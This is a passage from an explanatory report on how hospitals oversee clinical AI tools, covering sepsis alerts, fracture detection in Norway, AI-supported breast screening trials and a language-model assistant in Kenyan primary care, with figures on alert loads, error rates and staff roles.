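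However, the researchers did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. Clinicians can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with obvious signs. They dismissed more alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, and such patients may be more likely to die however quickly staff respond. Staff who answer alerts promptly may also be less busy or more attentive in general. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how ill a patient looked.

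The same problem affects the finding that patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier (a difference in medians, after adjustment). A clinician who confirms sepsis has usually decided to treat it, so some of this difference would exist even if the alert had not influenced the decision.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial, which could wrongly suggest that it was randomised. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a different alert at a single centre in Thailand, where 68 per cent of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show how many deaths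 TREWS prevents.

### The FDA clearance of 2026

Bayesian Health now sells the TREWS platform. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared the company's sepsis flag, which Medical Device Network identifies as part of TREWS. In its 12 May announcement, Bayesian Health (2026) said this was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive such clearance. Duke had worked with regulatory officials to keep Sepsis Watch out of the medical device category, but that exclusion would be hard to defend under the FDA's current view of time-critical software.

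The clearance summary reports a study of 7,732 visits at four hospitals. The device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis (79.4 per cent) and left 89.5 per cent of the others unflagged. The study's target was for the lower end of the first figure's confidence interval to exceed 80 per cent. It was 74.2 per cent, so the device missed the target, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole.

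A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so 79.4 per cent is not the share of patients who got an early warning. The summary also states that clinicians should not rely on the flag alone, and that nobody has validated the device for children, maternity patients, people within 90 minutes of surgery or trauma patients who are not yet stable. A hospital's plan should exclude these patients or describe how staff will watch for sepsis in them without the device. The company plans to monitor accuracy after sale, but the hospital still has to monitor whether anyone responds to the flags.

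### Setting the alert load

The number of alerts per true case in these systems depends heavily on what each study counted. The studies defined sepsis differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Software | What the count includes | Number per true case |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan | Each patient once | 8 |
| Epic, first version, Michigan | Every high score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 109 |
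| Epic, second version, four systems | Each patient once | 4 to 8 |
| Epic, second version, four systems | Every high score, for sepsis within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| Epic, second version, four systems | Every high score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| TREWS, 2018 to 2020 | Each patient once | 4 |
| Bayesian Health device, 2026 | Each patient once | 5 |
| Bayesian Health device, 2026 | Every flag | 9 |

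An oversight plan should state its limit in the unit that takes up staff time. This is the number of alerts when they appear as pop-ups, but closer to the number of patients to review when a nurse uses a dashboard.

Before launch, staff at Duke agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The team ran the software silently for three months, then chose the alert threshold with that limit in mind. In practice, about 7 patients a day were at high risk and another 14 met the sepsis criteria. The Johns Hopkins data support having a limit, because clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many in the previous 24 hours.

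Hospitals also need to set the alert threshold using data from their own patients. To find 60 per cent of cases with Epic's second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Some hospitals may prefer to silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the number of alerts, but the remaining ones are no more accurate. A patient who gets worse during those eight hours triggers no new alert, so someone has to reassess her in the meantime.

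### Response time, receiver and cover

The time limit for responding to an alert should depend on how much warning the software gives. In the study of Epic's second version, the median warning before a patient met the sepsis criteria was 7.3 hours at Michigan and 1.9 hours at Emory. With a three-hour limit, more than half of the correctly flagged patients at Emory could meet the criteria before anyone had to respond. A one-hour limit would be more sensible there, but clinicians at Johns Hopkins evaluated only 53 per cent of alerts within an hour. A hospital that chooses this limit will probably need extra staff or a backup.

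Each alert also needs a named receiver. Some pop-up alerts reach nobody until someone opens the patient's chart. Duke solved this by giving the tablet to one nurse per shift, and later used the record system to show which physician is covering each patient. That physician may be unable to come to the phone for an hour or two, so a plan could require the nurse to call a named deputy after 15 minutes.

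Oversight may work less well at night even when the rota covers it. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if it came between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. In the evening or overnight, they were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who had sepsis. A hospital should therefore report response times and dismissals separately for each shift.

During Duke's six-month pilot, Sepsis Watch was available 99.34 per cent of the time, which left about 29 hours without it. The interruptions included one planned update, two application failures and one occasion when the data stopped updating. A stop in updates is the most dangerous of these because the tablet can look normal while its information is hours old. The screen should show when the data was last updated and warn users when the data is too old.

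Someone has to tell staff when an outage begins, and staff then need another way to screen for sepsis, such as a score nurses calculate from vital signs. When the software is working again, the nurse on duty should review everyone who arrived while it was down. Hospitals with Epic's second version need the same manual screening every day for patients who are in their first hour and have no blood count yet.

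## Fracture detection at a Norwegian hospital trust

At Vestre Viken Hospital Trust in southern Norway, a patient whose X-ray the fracture detection software labels negative can go home at once, and a radiologist reads the image later. When sepsis software misses a patient, by contrast, she remains in hospital, where staff can still notice that she is getting worse.

The trust has four hospitals and an infirmary and serves about 500,000 people. Its fracture detection software, BoneView, comes from Gleamer. Norway's Directorate of Health commissioned an evaluation of the project. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, 2026) draws on 65 interviews and observation of staff at work. The evaluators did not work for the supplier, but they met the trust's project group every three weeks to discuss their findings.

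### From X-ray to discharge

BoneView analyses ordinary X-rays of patients aged two or older for fractures, dislocations, bone lesions and effusions (fluid in a joint). The radiographer takes the X-ray and sends it without the patient's identity to a server in Belgium. The result comes back as a traffic-light rating based on a confidence score. A score above 90 per cent counts as positive, 50 to 90 per cent as doubtful, and anything lower as negative. Negative results therefore include images that scored just below 50 per cent, although a score of 45 per cent doesn't necessarily mean a 45 per cent chance of a fracture, because such scores often don't match real frequencies.

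The radiographer sees BoneView's result first and sends patients with a positive result to the emergency department or orthopaedics, while those with a doubtful result wait for a radiologist. Patients with a negative result go home unless the emergency physician requests a consultation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* (2024). Before the trust introduced BoneView, patients usually went back to the emergency department and often waited several hours for a radiologist.

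Philips supplies the software platform, and its customer story *How Vestre Viken Hospital Trust is empowering precision care* (2026) says results arrive in under a minute. Severinsen found delays of 1.1 to 5 minutes. A radiographer may take 60 X-rays in a shift, so even a two-minute delay per X-ray adds up to two hours, which puts pressure on the person who is supposed to check the result.

Radiologists still read every image, but accounts differ on when. Severinsen reports that they do so the following day, and Philips says within the next available shift. Antonopoulos, who covered the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, reports that they sign off "as schedules allowed". These accounts could put the reading of a Friday evening X-ray on three different days, so an oversight plan needs a single time limit, stated in hours.

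This order of work changes who oversees each case. When the patient leaves, the radiographer may be the only professional who has compared the image with the result. A radiologist who finds an error can have the patient recalled, but only after the wrong discharge. Yet the trust did not consult radiographers before launch, although it had involved radiologists since procurement. Many radiographers welcomed the larger role, but some objected to taking on more responsibility without extra training or pay.

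Severinsen considers the risk low because a patient with a missed fracture would normally lose only a day. That is reasonable for a cracked finger, but an elderly patient with an undetected hip fracture could make it much worse by walking on it.

### Volumes, waiting times and errors

Three sets of totals show how use has grown. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually* gives early figures, and Line Tveiten, the trust's implementation leader, presented the next set.

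| Published | Who gave the figures | Patients | Waiting time saved | Consultations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Norwegian Centre for E-health Research | about 5,500 | 55 days | 15 a day |
| December 2024 | Tveiten, for the trust | over 35,000 | 250 days | over 6,000 |
| February 2026 | Philips | over 74,000 | 594 days | 13,800 |

The first launch was on 29 August 2023, so the early figures cover about three and a half months. However, Severinsen gives the same 55 days and 15 daily consultations for the first six months, so the period these figures cover is uncertain.

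Tveiten also reported that radiographers had discharged 8,500 patients directly. If all 250 days of saved waiting came from these patients, each saved an average of about 42 minutes. That is worthwhile, but less than the "several hours" patients often waited before. The trust measured these effects retrospectively, without a comparison group. It also standardised the workflow across its hospitals when it introduced the software, which may account for some of the saving.

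The project did not achieve its original aim of saving radiologists' time, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*. This is unsurprising, since radiologists still read every image.

The published error figures come mainly from tests before launch. Staff doubted the supplier's documentation, so the trust tested BoneView on 1,600 of its own images at the first hospital and about 300 at the others. AuntMinnieEurope reports an accuracy of 91.3 per cent for the software and 95.2 per cent for radiologists. With the software's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93 to 98 per cent. BoneView found some fractures they missed, but it performed less well on images of children and older adults and on old fractures. Severinsen adds in a 2025 presentation, *Implementering av kommersiell KI*, that orthopaedic doctors had to deal with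 more false positives.

None of these publications gives the number of patients who went home with a fracture. If one in 100 of the 8,500 did, the trust had to recall 85 people, and if one in 20 did, it had to recall 425. The radiologists' later readings should record these cases, so the trust could count them without a new study.

Even that count could be too low. The radiologist's normal reading screen displays the BoneView result, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether she reads the image first. A radiologist who sees "negative" might miss a fracture that the software missed, as the mammogram readers studied by Taib and colleagues missed unmarked cancers. A second radiologist would have to re-read a sample of images without seeing the result to find such cases.

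### The AI radiologists

Vestre Viken has appointed "AI physicians", radiologists with specific expertise in the software. *Roles and responsibilities*, part of a report on quality assurance of AI by Helsedirektoratet (the Directorate of Health), cites them as an example of the competent overseers that the EU's AI Act requires. Helse Sør-Øst (2025), the regional health authority, describes dedicated AI doctors as important to success.

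Neither account explains what training a radiologist needs for the post, how many hours are set aside for it or which cases she reviews. It is also unclear whether she may suspend BoneView or only advise someone who can. England's clinical safety officer, by contrast, has a defined set of documents to maintain.

Severinsen reports that a few radiologists helped choose and validate the software. That would be good preparation for the job, but knowing that BoneView is weak on children's X-rays doesn't give a radiologist the authority to stop colleagues from discharging children on a negative BoneView result. A hospital that copies the job title should put such powers in writing.

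### Running the tool after launch

Helsedirektoratet's report divides work on an AI system into phases. *Phase 5* calls for a new risk assessment, clinical validation and a handover with an operating plan before routine use begins. *Phase 6* covers operation, when the organisation monitors the system's safety, stability, performance and output quality for as long as it uses the system.

Management has overall responsibility. For larger organisations, the Directorate suggests an interdisciplinary group to discuss performance and risks and provide a clear route for decisions. Operations and IT staff keep the system running, while clinical experts train users and report faults. The group also includes specialists in privacy, security, law and data quality, as well as a system owner responsible for the system's value and compliance.

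Monitoring should include checks that input data are complete and in the expected format. Helsedirektoratet also warns of model drift, in which performance declines because the data or patients change. BoneView is static, meaning it doesn't learn from the trust's images, but a new X-ray machine or an older patient population could still make it less accurate.

Helsedirektoratet's *Logging and incident management* recommends that hospitals adapt their internal reporting systems to capture clinical and technical AI incidents. Staff can also report incidents through the national site melde.no. If performance declines, the hospital can change the workflow, request an update, or phase the system out and buy another.

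IT staff coordinate updates under this guidance. Vestre Viken could test a new version of BoneView on its existing 1,600 validation images, although staff would need to add recent cases.

The guidance on roles and incidents does not specify how often tasks should be done or who can withdraw a tool. The tasks in the table below come from the guidance or from Vestre Viken's workflow, but the frequencies and powers are mostly suggestions.

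| Role | Task | Frequency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Maintain the quality system and provide staff | Yearly review | Approve or end use |
| System owner | Check that the tool delivers value and meets the rules | Quarterly | Order an update, replacement or withdrawal |
| Operations manager and IT staff | Maintain the service and logs, coordinate updates | Daily, and at each update | Take a faulty system offline, hold back an untested version |
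| AI radiologist | Train users, review disagreements, report faults | Weekly | Restrict use to certain patients, suspend the tool the same day |
| Data quality lead | Check image quality and changes in the patient population | Monthly, and after each equipment change | Stop images from one machine going to the tool |
| Privacy, security and legal staff | Check data transfers, contracts and compliance | Yearly, and at each major change | Block an unlawful transfer |
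| Radiographer | Compare the image with the result | Every patient, before discharge | Send the patient to a doctor despite a negative result |
| Reporting radiologist | Read the image and write the report | Every image, within 24 hours | Overrule the result, have the patient recalled |

BoneView had been in use for more than a year when Severinsen gave her 2025 presentation. Her list of open questions still included how to monitor the tool after launch, who should do it and for how long.

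### When the radiographer suspects a fracture

Antonopoulos reports that Vestre Viken directs patients according to both BoneView's AI result and the radiographer's assessment. The two might conflict if, for example, BoneView finds no fracture on a wrist X-ray but the radiographer sees a faint line across the bone. The published accounts don't specify which prevails in such a case, or where the radiographer records the disagreement.

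Another trust in the region uses the same software and has published a detailed procedure, last revised on 30 March 2026. Under Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens*, the case would proceed as follows:

1. After about three minutes, the BoneView report appears behind the last X-ray, with the word "negative" in a blue circle.
2. The radiographer assesses both the images and the result. If she suspects a fracture, she can overrule the negative result without anyone's permission.
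3. She sends the woman to the injury clinic between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., or to the emergency centre at night.
4. She marks on the worklist where the patient has gone and writes in the referral notes that she disagrees with the software. This note is the record of the override.
5. A radiologist or a reporting radiographer reads the images as soon as possible.
6. If there is a fracture, the radiologist adds the case to a shared list of false positives and false negatives. Three named employees check the list "regularly".

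This is a good procedure, but it has gaps. Doubtful results get priority for reading, but a negative result that the radiographer disputes does not, even though a patient may be waiting. If the radiologist agrees with the software, the case doesn't go on the shared list, because BoneView made no error, so someone would have to search the referral notes to find out how often radiographers' overrides are right. The procedure also doesn't specify how often the list should be checked or what the three employees may do about a pattern of errors.

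If the radiographer had also seen nothing, the woman would have gone home. A radiologist who later found the fracture would call the injury clinic, where a nurse would contact her and arrange a visit. The procedure gives no deadline for the call and no next step if the patient doesn't answer.

Some of the Vestfold safeguards don't depend on how the radiographer reads the image. Children with a possible elbow fracture and patients with a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, see a doctor even when the result is negative. If the injury is more than 48 hours old, the radiographer first asks a clinic nurse. The GP can also write in the referral that the patient needs to see a doctor regardless of the result.

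BoneView marks images it cannot analyse as "out of scope", but it can still return a negative result for the examination as a whole. Radiographers must then examine the images with particular care.

The rule for doubtful results is harder to defend. During the day these patients go to the injury clinic, but between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. they go home. A fracture is just as likely at night, so the difference presumably reflects staffing. The procedure makes an exception when a radiographer suspects a fracture after a negative result, but not after a doubtful result at night. The radiographer would probably send the patient to a doctor anyway, but the procedure should explicitly allow this.

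Bergen plans a different division of work for its mobile X-ray service, which visits nursing homes. Under Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste* (2026), the radiographer gives the AI result to the nursing home doctor, who decides how to use it until the radiologist's final report arrives. The radiographer records whether she passed the result on. After a mistake, an investigator can use this record to tell whether the doctor knew the result when he made his decision.

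### Plans to reduce the radiologist's role

According to Philips, Vestre Viken aims to process 10 per cent of imaging examinations autonomously by 2026 and up to 20 per cent by 2030, "under radiologist supervision". For fractures, Severinsen raises the possibility of radiographers discharging patients with certain fracture types without a radiologist's oversight. Orthopaedic specialists might also assess positive images themselves, with AI support.

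Tveiten sees the local test results as evidence that BoneView could work autonomously for selected examinations, though it is currently approved only for decision support. The radiologists whom Severinsen's team interviewed thought it made too many mistakes to work autonomously, and they worried that new radiologists would get less practice if they saw fewer routine images.

Ending the later reading for some X-rays could finally save radiologists time, but it would remove the trust's routine way of finding missed fractures. Before making this change, the trust should publish how many fractures radiologists found in patients who had gone home, by body part and age group. After the change, radiologists should keep reading a random sample of the negative images, because a patient with a missed fracture may go to another hospital or never come back.

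## Breast screening with one human reader instead of two

Radiologists at Vestre Viken still read every X-ray, so nobody knows yet what would happen if they read fewer. There is firmer evidence from breast screening, where a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden compared the usual two human readers with a system in which software assigned most mammograms (breast X-rays) to only one.

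### Two readers and a consensus meeting

Most screening mammograms are normal, and a reader can easily miss an abnormal one, so European programmes usually have two people read each mammogram. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading, with a consensus meeting or a third reader when the two disagree. They also suggest that each reader read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year.

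Under the German rule described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with at least one head radiologist, and they recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains.

In England, *Breast screening*, the guidance for image readers in the NHS programme, requires double reading. Both readers of a mammogram may be specially trained radiographers, but if one person settles a disagreement between them, that person must be a third reader at consultant level.

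### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. It gave an extra flag to roughly the top 1 per cent of mammograms, and readers were to recall the women concerned unless the finding was obviously false. A reader could refer any difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

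About 92 per cent of the women in the AI group therefore had one reader. The software failed on 342 mammograms, and two radiologists read those in the usual way. This is a sensible default because a failure added a human check.

Readers were told to keep the marks hidden until they had finished their own reading, but they could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, and call this a "beneficial bias". A low score should make a reader slower to recall a healthy woman, and a score of 10 should make the reader look harder. The experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that a low score could also make a reader more likely to miss a cancer.

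### Detection, recall and workload

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

The detection rate was 29 per cent higher with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed, so doing fewer second readings did not lead to more of them.

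The readers often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women with the extra flag and dismissed about 400 flags, despite the instruction to recall in all but obvious cases. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists. Recalling all 400 women would have added greatly to the 772 false alarms, though some of the dismissals may have been wrong.

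### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer rate is a better test of the human checks than the detection rate, because the detection rate counts only cancers found at screening.

Suppose the software helps readers find ten extra cancers, but they miss five others that a second reader would have caught. The detection rate rises, and it doesn't include the five missed cancers. Any of those five that cause symptoms before the next screening round count as interval cancers. Detection can also rise through overdiagnosis, when screening finds cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding more of those does not reduce interval cancers.

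*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's main result. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93 women). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

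The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers when this software replaced most second readings. The researchers had decided in advance that this would be enough to accept the AI arrangement as "non-inferior". The 12 per cent difference could easily be due to chance, although The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* presents it as a reduction brought about by AI.

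Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. If $D$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ the number of interval cancers,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D + I}$$

For the AI group this is 338 out of 420. The result depends on $D$ as well as $I$, so overdiagnosis would raise it without protecting anyone. With AI, readers found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found. Finding them earlier would still be a benefit, but the trial's results for that round have not yet been published.

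Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some grow quickly after a truly normal mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31 per cent). The distinction between visible and invisible cancers isn't sharp, and *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used a middle category of "minimal signs" for such cases.

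This makes the 20 per cent margin more generous than it looks. If the Swiss share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after double reading would have been visible. The margin allows almost 19 more interval cancers. If all of these were visible cancers that the single reader had missed, such misses would have risen by nearly two-thirds, and the arrangement could still have counted as non-inferior. The observed number of interval cancers fell, so there is no sign that this happened.

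In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång describes a review that will determine which of the trial's interval cancers were visible. Her team is also running the software on the mammograms from the group without AI, to compare how well readers did on low-scoring images with and without seeing the score.

### The German second look

The German study, PRAIM, kept two readers per mammogram. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists chose between their usual software and a viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the AI viewer.

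The viewer, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without any marks. If she judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and she had to confirm or change her decision.

| Step in the AI group | Mammograms | Share of the previous step |
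|---|---|---|
| All women | 260,739 | |
| Software rates the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Reader has passed it and sees the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Reader accepts the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman is recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Tests confirm cancer | 204 | 38% |

Readers saw an alert for fewer than one woman in 100, or about 11 alerts per cancer found. That is a light load, and readers seem to have taken the alerts seriously. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for the highly suspicious mammograms, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a tag.

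The 204 cancers were 12 per cent of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Most of them probably would have been, but the other reader could have found some, since one suspicious reading was enough to call a consensus conference.

Readers rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of these rejections must have spared healthy women a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. In the meantime, a programme could send every rejected alert to the consensus conference. In PRAIM this would have added at most 1,156 cases to the existing 32,341, an increase of less than 4 per cent.

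After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with a similar recall rate. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. The 2025 paper has no interval-cancer results, so it can't show whether the extra detection prevented later harm.

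### Before the reading and after it

In MASAI, the software decides how many people will read each mammogram before anyone has looked at it. This saves a great deal of work, but a lone reader has no colleague to catch her mistakes. If a mammogram with a cancer scores between 1 and 7, she also has no mark on the image to help her spot it.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers and 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. If the first figure held in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers found by double reading would have scored lower and had only one reader. That reader would still find many of them but would miss any that only the second reader had noticed, and the software would have to make up for those by helping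 readers find other cancers.

The PRAIM alert appears after the reader has made her first judgement and shows her a specific place on the image to look at again. The system records that judgement, the alert and her response, which few of the tools discussed so far do. However, the alert does not reduce the number of readings, and it does not appear when the software has also missed the cancer.

Readers saw the "normal" tag in advance, however, and spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues say that such labels may "exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls, which is close to the Swedish idea of a beneficial bias. Readers in the AI group still found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms. In the control group, where the software applied the tag without displaying it, readers found 25 among 107,164.

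The rate was 1.3 cancers per 10,000 with the tag on display and 2.3 without it. The tag may have made readers less careful, but the figures are unadjusted and based on 45 cancers, and the readers chose which mammograms to read with AI.

The two kinds of intervention can be combined. In MASAI, a single reader examined mammograms with scores of 8 and 9, switching on the software's marks after finishing her own reading. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a third approach. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how mammograms above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even when both radiologists had passed them. The conference prevents one hurried person from dismissing the alert, but takes more of the group's time.

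### Objections to the two studies

PRAIM was not randomised, and the way radiologists switched between viewers biased its results. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This left the control group with more cancers than it should have had. The researchers changed their analysis plan to give most weight to comparable cases read by radiologists who used both viewers. The correction roughly doubled the difference in detection, from about 0.5 to 1.0 per 1,000.

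Eisemann and colleagues defend the correction with several checks. In one, they applied their method to a placebo with a true effect of zero, and it gave an estimate of 0.8 per cent. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so some bias could remain. Some of the paper's authors also worked for Vara. The counts of alerts and responses are more secure because they don't depend on comparing the groups.

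MASAI avoids this problem through randomisation, but 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience and 11 read over 5,000 mammograms a year. A less practised reader working alone might miss more. PRAIM partly addresses this by including radiologists regardless of experience, but every mammogram still had two readers. Neither study shows how a newcomer performs alone. A programme could reserve single reading for readers who meet a minimum annual volume and have good detection figures.

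Readers' experience with the software may also affect detection. According to Sánchez, the increase in detection among MASAI's first 80,033 participants was about 20 per cent and not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the later rise to 29 per cent could reflect practice and growing trust in the software. That trust could become a weakness if the software's performance declines.

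Each study also used only one company's software. MASAI used mammography machines from a single manufacturer, while PRAIM included machines from five. The two software products were different but gave results in the same direction, which is reassuring. These results can't be assumed to apply to a third product, because its score of 10 may mean something else.

As with Epic's sepsis model, the same product can behave differently in a new place. MASAI's software was supposed to give about a tenth of mammograms the top score, but gave it to 7.2 per cent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 NHS sites, without affecting care, its threshold needed recalibration because the data differed from earlier data. In a system like MASAI's, such a shift changes how many women get a second reader, and no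 individual radiologist would notice. Someone should check every week what share of mammograms gets each score, and return to double reading if any share moves outside set limits.

### Guidance and practice in 2026

As of July 2026, the European guidelines suggest AI support for double reading but advise against single reading with AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. According to the European Commission's *Working groups*, the guideline panel made both recommendations in July 2023, before the MASAI results of 2025 and 2026.

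Italy has gone further. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new national guidelines suggest using AI to select which mammograms need two readers and which need one, much as in MASAI, but advise against letting it replace the second reader altogether. The guidelines aren't binding, and Paola Mantellini of the National Screening Observatory calls for careful local monitoring of accuracy.

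Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mostly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. In Germany, Katalinic, the senior author of the PRAIM paper, argues in a sponsored AuntMinnieEurope article, *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, that the evidence justifies giving up human double reading when AI is in use.

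PRAIM offers only indirect support for this. Its researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal", which is equivalent to releasing negative genomic results automatically. Readings would have fallen by 57 per cent, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, but the 20 cancers that readers found despite the tag would have been missed. The calculation also can't show how readers would behave if they saw only the more suspicious half of the mammograms.

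In its EDITH trial, the NHS is testing software in place of the second human reader, a step the Italian guidelines reject. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) gives the trial's size as 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Outside the trial, the NHS still requires two human readers.

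## A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Breast screening programmes can consider removing one of two readers, but primary care usually has only one clinician, and nobody checks her work before the patient leaves. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has added such a check using a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice.

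### What each colour requires

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background of the patient record. The clinical officer fills in the main complaint, her notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. Each time she leaves one of these fields, the record system sends what she has entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

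| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinical officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open the message |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before she continues |

The clinician always makes the final decision. She can leave her entry unchanged even after a red alert, and AI Consult cannot change a diagnosis or block a prescription.

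WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri could have carried on without opening the alert because it was yellow.

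Penda first considered running the check when the patient went to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinical officer had often explained her plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60 per cent of visits.

Penda also had to limit the number of alerts. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were normal at Penda, so the team relaxed that threshold. Missing vital signs still always trigger a red alert. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off a new check and another alert, until the engineers changed the trigger.

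### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, in effect at random. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to the 49 who did not. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) The main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April, after a month-long introductory period.

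A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. With AI Consult, diagnostic errors were 16 per cent less common (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and treatment errors 13 per cent less common (7 to 18). This is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

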